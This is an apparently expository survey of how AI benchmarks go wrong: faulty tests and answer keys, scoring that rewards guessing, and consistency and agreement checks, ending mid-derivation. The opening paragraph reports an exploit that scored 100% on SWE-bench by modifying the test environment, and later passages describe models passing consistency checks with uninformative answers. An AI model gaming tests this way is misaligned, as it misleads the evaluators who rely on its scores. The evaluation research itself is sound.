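In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe flaws in the tests used by SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. When 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The screening eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remaining ones make up SWE-bench Verified. A year later, 26 of those 500 turned out to have tests that accepted incorrect repairs. One exploit scored 100% without solving any task, because submissions could modify the environment in which the tests ran.

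A task's instructions sometimes contradict its tests. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used language models to look for such conflicts in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to review. They found 12 defects, and the benchmark's designers confirmed all of them. One task asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but its test checked for names such as "Foscarnet", so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

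Code can also pass good tests and still be unfit to use, because a test of whether a function returns the right value can't show whether the next programmer will be able to maintain the code. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The model passed the human-written tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged none of its work ready to merge. Common problems were inadequate tests of the new code, poor formatting and poor general code quality. Models have improved greatly since then, so those figures are of little use for judging current ones.

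### How an incomplete key reverses a ranking

Suppose each of 100 questions has five right answers, but the key lists only one. Model A is always right, but it spreads its answers evenly over the five, so it scores only 20. Model B is right on only 60 questions, but on those it always gives the listed answer, so it scores 60. The benchmark places B 40 points ahead, even though A answers 40 more questions correctly.

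Each score is the model's accuracy multiplied by the share of its right answers that the key lists:

- Model A: 100% × 20% = 20%
- Model B: 60% × 100% = 60%

Adding right answers to the key would help, but slowly. A scores 40 when the key lists two of the five right answers, ties B at 60 with three, and leads only with four. Adding more questions of the same kind would not help. B's tendency to give the listed answer isn't necessarily a sign of skill. That answer may simply be the best known, or B may have learned from the same web pages as the person who wrote the key.

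The mistake takes little work to find. An expert who read 20 of each model's rejected answers would see that all of A's were right and all of B's were wrong.

In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) give AI agents raw measurements from spatial biology, the study of where genes are active within tissue. They ask for a scientific conclusion in a fixed vocabulary, so that it can be checked against an answer key. They took candidate answers from claims in published papers, but excluded many because other analysts could not reproduce them from the data. They acknowledge that the same data can support several valid conclusions, and that their grader inevitably rejects some valid claims they had not anticipated.

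The best systems passed 8 of 72 attempts, or 11.1%. In some of the 64 failed attempts, the agent may have reached a defensible conclusion that the grader could not accept. The score therefore measures how often an agent reaches the conclusion the designers chose, and the agent may do sound science more often than that.

### How often answer keys are wrong

The best-known dispute over an answer key concerns *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions designed to be too hard for the models of the time. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of its tools and independent experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the published literature contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported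 about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* gives FutureHouse's exact figure for contradicted answers as 29%, with a margin of 3.7 points.

Ríos traces the errors to the selection rule, which favoured questions that leading models got wrong. As in the example of the 1,000 submitted questions, such a rule raises the share of questions with faulty answer keys. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, expert reviewers also spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

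Scale AI, one of the two organizations behind the exam, then did its own check and found an error rate of 18%, according to an update to the post that quotes FutureHouse. On a health-focused subset, the rate of expert disagreement rose from 18% to 25% under a different review procedure. The true error rate is uncertain, partly because experts and papers can also be wrong, but every estimate is high. If 18% to 29% of the answer keys in these subjects are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 71% to 82%.

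FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted. *HLE-Verified* (2026) later provided a checked and revised version of the whole exam, with disputed questions in a separate set. Separating them is better than assigning each one an official answer, because a wrong official answer does more harm than leaving the question out.

Another kind of evidence comes from having people recheck labels that differ from models' answers. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash decide whether summaries of news articles contained anything the article did not support, using two datasets that people had already labelled. Two human adjudicators then reviewed up to 100 cases per dataset in which the two models and the label did not all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, the adjudicators sided with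 the models in 15 of 21 cases (71%) in one dataset and 55 of 63 (87%) in the other.

These percentages probably overstate how often the labels were wrong. The adjudicators were two of the study's authors, and they saw the models' reasons and the passages the models had marked as unsupported. In the larger dataset, they sided with the models in all 34 cases where both models reported an error and the label did not, compared with 21 of the 29 where the label reported an error and both models did not. The marked passages may have helped the adjudicators see real errors, or may have persuaded them of errors that weren't there. The study also did not recheck cases where both models agreed with the label, though all three could have been wrong. Correcting only the disputed labels tends to raise the models' scores.

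### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Even with a perfect answer key, a benchmark can encourage bad answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

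Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. Developers choose and tune models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". In one example, they asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The arithmetic about expected scores is certain, but it is harder to establish how much of models' actual guessing it explains. The same researchers repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026).

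The original SimpleQA results show how much the marking rule matters. The first three columns in this table come from Wei and colleagues, and the last shows the score when each wrong answer loses a point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7.2 |

GPT-4o leads by about 9 points if wrong answers carry no penalty and trails by about 15 if each one loses a point. SimpleQA's usual score, the harmonic mean of its two accuracy figures, reduces the incentive to guess but does not remove it. Under that score, a model gains on average from guessing whenever its chance of being right is more than half its current score, so a model scoring 60% should guess even with a 31% chance of being right.

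Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it needs to be. For a confidence target t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 50%, a mistake costs 1 point. With a target of 75% it costs 3 (their text gives 2, which does not fit their formula), and with 90% it costs 9. At the 75% target, a model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should decline to answer. One that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

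Without a stated target, a model has no information about how cautious to be. Kalai and colleagues also want stated targets added to the main benchmarks, since developers can ignore a separate test of honesty while they compete on the others. An evaluator can vary the target and check whether the model declines to answer more often as the penalty for mistakes rises. The scheme still treats all mistakes as equally serious, and it gives no special credit for a useful partial answer or a clarifying question.

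Penalties also make a faulty key more harmful. In the example with five right answers, a 1-point penalty would give Model A 20 − 80 = −60 and Model B 60 − 40 = 20. B's false lead would double from 40 points to 80. An evaluator should therefore check the key before adding penalties.

### Signs that a conversion has gone wrong

Several warning signs are visible in the results themselves:

- Nearly every model misses the same question. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, went back to the original exam for each multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions and none in two other exams. Some of the other flagged questions were just hard. This check can't find a wrong key that the models happen to match, so it is worth rereading a few questions that every model "passed".
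- Strong models agree on an answer that is missing from the key. They may share a mistake, but someone should look it up.
- A model scores higher than the share of keys that an audit found to be correct. Some of its points must then come from matching wrong answers, possibly because it saw the key in training.
- An empty submission passes the tests, or the designers' own solution fails them.
- A reasonable change in the matching rule moves scores by more than the gap between two models. Accepting numerical ranges moved Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.9 points, so a lead of 1 point on that benchmark would mean little without knowing how the grader treated numbers.
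- Most of the original questions have disappeared. If an evaluator starts with 500 real requests and can convert only 100, the score describes those 100, and the evaluator needs another method for the other 400.

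## Checking a model's answers against each other

Many questions can't be put into a form that an evaluator can check. For example, nobody can yet mark a model's answer to "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" But an evaluator can also ask the model, "Will half of the US Senate or fewer be women in 2035?" If the model answers yes to both questions, the evaluator knows that one answer is wrong, even though nobody will know which one until 2035.

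A consistency check compares a model's answers with each other, so it needs no answer key, and a program can run it thousands of times. As in software testing, failing the check is stronger evidence of a wrong answer than passing is of correct ones.

### The rule behind the check

Fluri and colleagues, who took the idea from metamorphic testing, state it as a rule with two relations. P is a relation between questions, and Q is a relation between their true answers:

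if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) holds

If a relation P between several questions holds, and P implies a relation Q between their true answers, then a model whose answers break Q has answered at least one question wrong. The evaluator only has to be sure that P holds and that it implies Q.

An evaluator might ask a model to predict the men's 100-metre world record in 2032 and in 2036. Because both questions concern the same record, the time for the later year can't be slower. A model that predicts 9.50 seconds for 2032 and 9.55 for 2036 must therefore be wrong about at least one of them. If the record turns out to be 9.40 in both years, both predictions are wrong, though the check proved only that at least one was.

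A model's 60% forecast may be reasonable even if the event doesn't happen. But if the model gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite, at least one of those probabilities must be wrong, because they should add up to 100% whether or not the event happens.

### Which relations to test

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten relations between forecasts. The table lists the most useful ones and adds transitivity, which applies to comparisons.

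| Relation | Questions | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | One question in two wordings | The answers are the same |
| Negation | Will A happen? Will A fail to happen? | One yes and one no, or probabilities that add up to 1 |
| Conjunction | A; B; both A and B | "Both" is no likelier than A or B alone, and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Monotonicity | Will the film earn $100 million? $200 million? | The second is no likelier than the first |
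| Transitivity | Is essay A better than B? B than C? A than C? | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C |
| Conditional probability | A; B, given that A happens; both | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |

One of Paleka and colleagues' examples pairs a forecast about an American law on AI in energy management with one about a national AI policy in Canada. Suppose a model gives the law a 70% chance and the policy a 60% chance. To be consistent, its forecast for both must lie between 30% and 60%. The lower limit is 30% because the two chances add up to 130%, so the events must overlap at least 30% of the time.

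*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) defines transitivity for inferences (if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z). The same test works for rankings, where a model that prefers essay A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Comparing three essays in pairs can produce eight patterns of verdicts, two of which are circular (for example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). A model that tossed a coin for each comparison would therefore produce a circle only 25% of the time, so a 10% rate of circles is worse than it sounds.

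Circular preferences can also come from the standard of comparison. Suppose a grader prefers whichever essay wins on at least two of three criteria, and three essays rank A, B, C for argument; B, C, A for style; and C, A, B for accuracy. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, even though every comparison is correct. An evaluator who wants a strict test has to ask about one criterion at a time.

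### Writing and vetting the questions

Paleka and colleagues collected forecasting questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write others from news articles. GPT-4o then wrote the negations, conjunctions and other variants, including detailed rules for deciding each outcome. Random combinations of questions are often absurd, such as one about SpaceX's value given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production. A model therefore scored 2,000 combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the top 200 for each relation. An automatic check then rejected sets of questions that lacked the intended logical structure.

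The details of these questions are easy to get wrong. One of the researchers' example questions is titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but its rules count any landing up to December 31, 2030. Suppose a model answers 5% based on the title, then gives 90% to a negation written from the rules. The forecasts add up to 95% rather than 100%, but the model may be consistent and think that a first landing during 2030 has a 5% chance.

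In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase benchmark questions and used judge models to reject paraphrases that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with the automatic verdicts on about 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs, a rough indication of how well automatic vetting works.

A test set with 3% faulty pairs is good enough for a weak model but perhaps not for a strong one. If a model fails 30% of all pairs, the faulty ones hardly matter. If it fails 5%, they could account for more than half of its failures. Someone can correct for this by reading the failed pairs, which takes little time when there are few.

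### How much error a contradiction rate proves

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 1,000 yes/no questions and the negation of each one. On 120 of the pairs, the model contradicts itself by answering yes twice or no twice. Exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong. In each of the other 880 pairs the answers are opposite, so they are either both right or both wrong. If both are wrong in k of the 880 pairs, then

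number of wrong answers = 120 + 2k

- If k is 0, 120 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, or 6%.
- If k is 880, 1,880 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, or 94%.

The contradictions prove that at least 6% of the answers are wrong. The figure could be as high as 94%, because answers that are consistent with each other can still all be wrong.

The two answers in a pair usually do not go wrong independently. A model that has wrongly learned that a drug is safe will say yes to "Is it safe?" and no to "Is it unsafe?", adding two errors and no contradiction. Assuming independence would narrow the range of possible error rates. If each answer is wrong with probability e, the expected share of contradictory pairs would be 2e(1 − e). Setting this to 12% gives an error rate of about 6.4% or 93.6%, and common sense might exclude the second. Because errors often occur together, the 6.4% estimate is probably too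 low, and the check cannot show by how much.

The count also depends on each answer appearing in only one pair. If an evaluator compares one question with nine paraphrases of it, and the model answers the original differently from all nine, the nine contradictions prove only one wrong answer. For questions with more than two possible answers, both answers in a contradictory pair can be wrong, so the upper limit rises to 100%. If the 1,000 pairs are a random sample of a larger set, the 12% has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the minimum error rate for the whole set is roughly 5% to 7%.

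### Measuring contradictions between probabilities

A model that gives a candidate a 48% chance in one run and 50% in the next is not seriously inconsistent. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure how inconsistent a set of forecasts is by its arbitrage, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model.

The model's probabilities are the opening prices in a market where each trade moves the price. If prices were fixed, a trader could repeat a winning bet forever, so every inconsistency would be worth an infinite amount. A trader who moves an event's price from p₀ to p earns log p − log p₀ if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) if it doesn't, where log is the natural logarithm.

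For negation, let a = F(x), the model's probability for the event, and b = 1 − F(not x), the probability for the event that its other forecast implies. A consistent model has a = b. The trader moves both to a single value p and earns:

- 2 log p − log(ab) if the event happens
- 2 log(1 − p) − log[(1 − a)(1 − b)] if it doesn't

Raising p increases the profit if the event happens and reduces the profit if it doesn't. The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two, so it is highest where they are equal. Solving for p gives

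p = √(ab) ÷ [√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))]

and putting this value back into either line gives

guaranteed profit = −2 log[√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))]

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of a = 0.6 and its negation b = 0.5. The two square roots are then √0.30 = 0.5477 and √0.20 = 0.4472. Their sum is 0.9949, so the profit is −2 log 0.9949, or about 0.0102. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, so this pair just fails. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 give a profit of about 0.0001 and pass.

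The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they score 0.057, more than five times as much. This makes sense because they imply an 11% and a 1% chance that the event won't happen, and that difference would matter a great deal to someone buying insurance.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) look for the best bet across a whole group of forecasts, with a limit on the total stake. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to a stock's return falling in two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A trader who bets a third of a unit on each part and a third against the whole makes about 0.011 units whatever the stock does.

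Some disagreement between a model's answers is only random variation between runs. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) measured this with Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. The study asked every question twice and used the differences to estimate how inconsistent a perfectly coherent system with the same variation would appear. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The coherent system's totals would have been off by 0.013 on average, while Jev's were off by 0.064, so random variation did not explain most of Jev's inconsistency.

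A model's consistency score also depends on how the evaluator extracts a probability. For a comparison model, Qwen3.8-27B, the average miss was 0.293 when Li and colleagues read the probability from the first word of its reply, and 0.122 when they asked it to state a number. The first method tended to give totals below 1, and the second totals above 1.

### Early experiments in chess, forecasting and law

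In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing about the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a real game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68%, recommended a move, and put the chance at 0% after Black played it.

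Giving the chess engine Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that looked for positions where Leela fails found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. A model can therefore have a low failure rate on random questions and still make serious errors that a deliberate search would find.

The forecasting experiment tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The table shows how often each model's forecasts broke a relation by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For negation, this means that the probabilities the model gave to an event happening and not happening added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

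| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Each relation has its own scale, so the table is fairer for comparing models than for comparing relations. Random variation accounted for less than 20% of the large failures in a repeat of the paraphrase test.

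The legal experiments concern questions that people disagree about. Judges may differ over whether a suspect should get bail, but few would say that a longer criminal record should help. Fluri and colleagues took 1,560 real suspects and wrote ten variants of each one's record, some better and some worse. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a variant with a worse record. Finding these faults did not require anyone to decide who deserved bail.

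A separate model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When the researchers paraphrased the fact that most influenced the model's prediction, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. Paraphrasing a random fact rarely changed a prediction.

### Whether consistent models are also accurate

A contradiction proves an error, but evaluators would often also like to use consistency to choose the better of two forecasters before any outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues tested whether this works, using questions whose outcomes had since become known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

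Across forecasters, total arbitrage had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions from news articles. The correlations varied a lot between relations. They were 0.92 and 0.71 for conditional probability but 0.60 and −0.36 for negation, so on the news questions, forecasters with fewer negation errors tended to have slightly worse Brier scores. The researchers tested few forecasters, left out any that scored worse than 0.25, and note that better models are likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation of 0.92 is encouraging, but it is the highest among ten relations and comes from few models, so it may not hold for other models.

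Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern with 15 models that forecast daily stock returns. The models' rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, but the models differed much more in consistency than in accuracy. The least consistent model had about 100 times the guaranteed loss of the most consistent one, while all the Brier scores lay between 0.197 and 0.216. Some of the models had training data from after the test period, which may have improved their accuracy.

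Another use is to find the questions a particular model is likely to get wrong. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests seven frontier models on the law of total probability. In each problem, the model gets some records, such as how many of a news source's past reports were accurate, and must infer a hidden fact from them, such as whether the source is careful. In separate prompts, it estimates how likely a new claim is to be true, how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is to be true if the source is careful and if it is not.

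Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the source is careful, and a 90% chance that the claim is true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. The claim's overall chance should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. If the model answers 70% when asked directly, the two figures differ by 8 percentage points. Potash measures such gaps in log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], which makes this one 0.42. Near 50%, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

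The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the least consistent of the seven models. Every problem had a known answer, so Potash could compare the gaps with the errors. For each model, problems with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on problems with a gap above 0.5 as on problems with a gap of 0.1 or less.

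Potash points out that part of this is arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Still, an evaluator who wants to find mistakes and has time to check only 20 of 500 answers would do better to start with those that have the largest gaps than to pick at random.

The gap doesn't show which route is wrong. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the answer built from parts was closer to the truth on 64% of the problems with large gaps, while for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answer had the smaller average error. Large gaps are also rare in the strongest models. GPT-6.1 Sol had a gap above 0.5 in only 2 of 130 cases, yet its direct answers missed the truth by 0.34 on average, about four times its average gap. Some of that error was unavoidable, because many problems described probabilities only in words such as "usually". But someone who checked only the model's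 consistency would have missed most of its error.

### Repeating and rewording a question

The simplest consistency check is to ask the same question several times. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model that hasn't learned the answer may give a different one each time. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, uses this variation to look for false statements in long answers. It samples several responses to the same prompt and checks whether they support each sentence of the original. If the original gives a scientist's birthplace as Lyon and the other samples name four different cities, the birthplace is probably made up.

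For short answers, an evaluator can use semantic entropy, which measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. The evaluator groups samples that mean the same thing and computes

entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of samples in each group. Suppose a model answers a question about a painkiller ten times, with "paracetamol" four times, "acetaminophen" four times and "ibuprofen" twice. Grouped by wording, the entropy is 1.05. But paracetamol and acetaminophen are two names for the same drug, so there are really only two groups, of eight and two, and the entropy is 0.50. If all ten samples agreed, it would be zero.

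Zero entropy shows that the model is stable, but its answers can still be wrong. A widespread misconception in the training data would produce the same wrong answer every time. Novikova and colleagues also warn that a high temperature, the sampling setting that controls randomness, can make a model produce words it would not normally use and so look less consistent than it is.

Resampling also misses errors that depend on the wording. Faghih and colleagues had four models answer questions from three benchmarks, with each question worded seven ways and each wording sampled five times. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to the same question differed in correctness more often when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. For Qwen-3 8B on a benchmark of common misconceptions, they differed 17.2% of the time when the wording changed and 6.6% when it didn't.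 An evaluator who only resampled would have overestimated how dependable that model was.

The main part of the study scored more than 20 models on six benchmarks, using at least five wordings of each question. Two models with the same average score can behave very differently. Suppose model A answers half of the questions correctly in every wording and the other half in none, while model B answers every question correctly in half of its wordings. Both average 50%. Given five random wordings of a random question, A has a 50% chance of getting all five right, and B has a 3% chance. The chance of getting at least one right is still 50% for A but 97% for B.

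Less extreme versions of this are common. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose averages were within 2 points of each other. In about half the pairs, one model was better if one success in five attempts was enough, and the other was better if all five had to succeed. A user who can recognize a good answer and try again might prefer B, while an automated system that acts on each answer needs A.

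These results rely on answer keys. Without a key, an evaluator would see that model B keeps changing its answer but wouldn't know which wording gave the right one. If model A repeated the same wrong answers, the evaluator couldn't tell the half of the questions it always gets right from the half it always gets wrong.

Some inconsistency remains however many answers are averaged. Potash asked some problems in three wordings to separate noise from lasting disagreement. If the gaps between a model's two routes are +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, they average to zero and asking several times would fix the inconsistency, but gaps of +0.5, +0.4 and +0.6 mean that the model's judgments conflict. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but after a correction for noise the lasting part was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026)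 reports that taking more samples reduced errors in models' stated confidence but increased inconsistencies between answers to equivalent questions.

Rewording is also useful for moral questions. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on paraphrases of 10,000 moral questions. They used a language model to extract the general principle behind each answer, such as "you should keep your promises", and measured how similar the principles were across paraphrases. Higher scores mean more consistency, and the best model scored 0.681. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4. On two ordinary benchmarks, consistency was not directly related to accuracy.

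If a model answers a moral question differently when it is paraphrased, its advice depends on the phrasing, which is a fault on almost any moral view. If the question has no true answer, though, the difference doesn't prove that either answer is false. Scores below 1 also partly reflect mistakes by the model that wrote the paraphrases.

### Consistent and wrong, or consistent by saying nothing

The main objection to consistency checks is that a model can pass them with bad answers. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's probabilities are fully consistent with each other, but anyone who invested based on them would lose a fortune. Flat-earth astronomy could also pass if its believers worked out its consequences carefully enough.

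A model's answers can also be consistent but uninformative. Li and colleagues tested Jev on items to which exactly one of three labels applies. For each label, they asked whether it applies, whether it doesn't, and whether one of the other two does. They point out that a system could pass every check without reading the item by answering 1/3 to the first question and 2/3 to the other two. Its answers to a statement and its negation would add up to 1, as would its answers for the three labels, and its answer for each pair of labels would equal the sum of its answers for the two labels separately.

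A system that answers 50% to every forecasting question passes the paraphrase and negation checks and stays within the limits on the probability of a conjunction. It fails the conditional probability check because if A has a 50% chance, and B has a 50% chance given A, the chance of both is 25%, but the system would answer 50%.

Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, found empty consistency in real models. They gave four small models 204 logic problems, each with some premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the premises prove the conclusion and whether they prove its opposite. It is fine to answer no to both, since the premises may settle nothing, but not to answer yes to both. If p and q are the model's probabilities of answering yes to the two questions, then

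- commitment = p + q
- violation = the amount by which p + q exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't

A model that answers both questions with a probability of 0.1 has a commitment of 0.2 and no violation. Any other model whose probabilities add up to 1 or less also has no violation, however poor its reasoning.

Qwen2.5-3B had an average violation of only 0.025, but it reached a definite verdict on just 7.4% of the problems, or about 15 of them. TinyLlama-1.1B reached one on 79.4% and violated the rule on every problem. A ranking by consistency alone would put Qwen first, so in practice a model can top such a ranking while rarely reaching a definite verdict. The four models are tiny by current standards, and "uncertain" is the correct verdict for some of the problems, so these results are only weak evidence about today's best models.

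Stated confidence can hide inconsistency in a similar way. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* found that common methods of measuring a model's confidence gave scores bunched near 1.0, which made the model look more consistent than it was. A method with a wider range of scores showed that in 31% of cases the model was less confident in a statement than in a second statement that implied it.

Several repairs are available, and an evaluator can combine them:

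- Report how often the model gives a definite answer alongside its contradiction rate. Mohammad and Hasan recommend this, and it would expose Qwen2.5-3B immediately.
- Include relations that a constant answer breaks. Conditional probability is one. Another is to change the question so that the answer has to change. If a dog's dose is 5 mg per kilogram, doubling the dog's weight must double the dose, so a model that always says 50 mg fails.
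- Add some questions with known answers. Li and colleagues took the label to which each system gave the highest probability and compared it with the reference label. Jev's choice was correct for 63.8% of items. The system that always answers 1/3 has no highest label and could only guess, with a success rate of about 33%.
- Choose from many relations at random, or have another model look for the ones most likely to fail, as Paleka and colleagues suggest.

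None of these detects a model that is informative, decisive and consistently mistaken about questions whose answers nobody knows.

### When consistency becomes a training target

If contradictions prove errors, training a model to avoid them might make it more accurate, but the model might instead learn an easier way to pass the checks. Fluri and colleagues saw a mild version of this in 2023, when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

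Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that queries a base model on several related questions and replaces its forecasts with the trader's consistent prices. If the base model gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its negation, the new forecast for the event is 0.55. The adjustment made the forecasts more consistent on the relations it used, but it did not reliably improve their consistency on other relations or their accuracy.

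The gain is so small because moving to the trader's price is guaranteed to improve the combined logarithmic score on the two questions by exactly the arbitrage profit, which is only 0.01 in this example. The correction removes the contradiction without adding any information about the event, so the score on the original question can still get worse. If the event happens, the forecast of 0.55 scores worse on that question than 0.6 would have.

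Training a model to forecast can reduce some kinds of inconsistency and increase others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting. Average arbitrage fell by 75% for conjunctions and 33% for paraphrases, but rose by 46% for negations.

The most successful attempt so far trains a model for both consistency and accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) start with a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 that searches the news. For each question, another model writes related ones, such as its negation and a chain of events in which each implies the next. The forecaster answers them all separately. A smaller model then reads all the forecasts and their reasoning and revises the probabilities. Its training penalizes inaccurate forecasts, contradictions, and large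 departures from the original forecasts.

On questions published after that model's release, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

Yuan and colleagues also asked an untrained model to reconcile the forecasts. It removed every contradiction, but the Brier score got 4% worse. An evaluator looking only at consistency would have preferred the untrained model to the trained one, which still contradicted itself occasionally. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set also removed every contradiction, and it improved the Brier score by 2.8%. All three methods left very little inconsistency but had quite different effects on accuracy, which could be measured only against real outcomes.

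Training a model to satisfy a relation also makes that relation a weaker test. If a developer has penalized negation errors for months, few will remain, and an evaluator can learn little from their absence about errors that nobody penalized. The evaluator should ask which relations the developer used and test others, preferably ones written after training ended.

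## Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

A consistency check compares one model's answers to different questions. An evaluator with several models can also compare their answers to the same question. If the models make mistakes independently, the evaluator can estimate each model's accuracy from how often they agree, without knowing any of the correct answers. The main problem with applying this method to language models is that their mistakes are mostly not independent.

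The method is decades old. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's rate of measurement error in patient records, even when the patient's true response isn't available.

### Three agreement rates give three accuracies

The simplest case has yes/no questions and models that are equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. Suppose models A and B have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and make errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

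q = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a tidier equation:

2q − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

If a model's accuracy is p, its edge over guessing is 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a model that is always right. The agreement rate between two models gives one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough to determine their accuracies. An agreement rate of 58% could come from two models that are each 70% accurate, or from one that is always right and one that is right 58% of the time.

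A third model, C, settles it, because three models form three pairs. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 68%, and B and C on 62%. The products of their edges are then:

- A × B = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48
- A × C = 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36
- B × C = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

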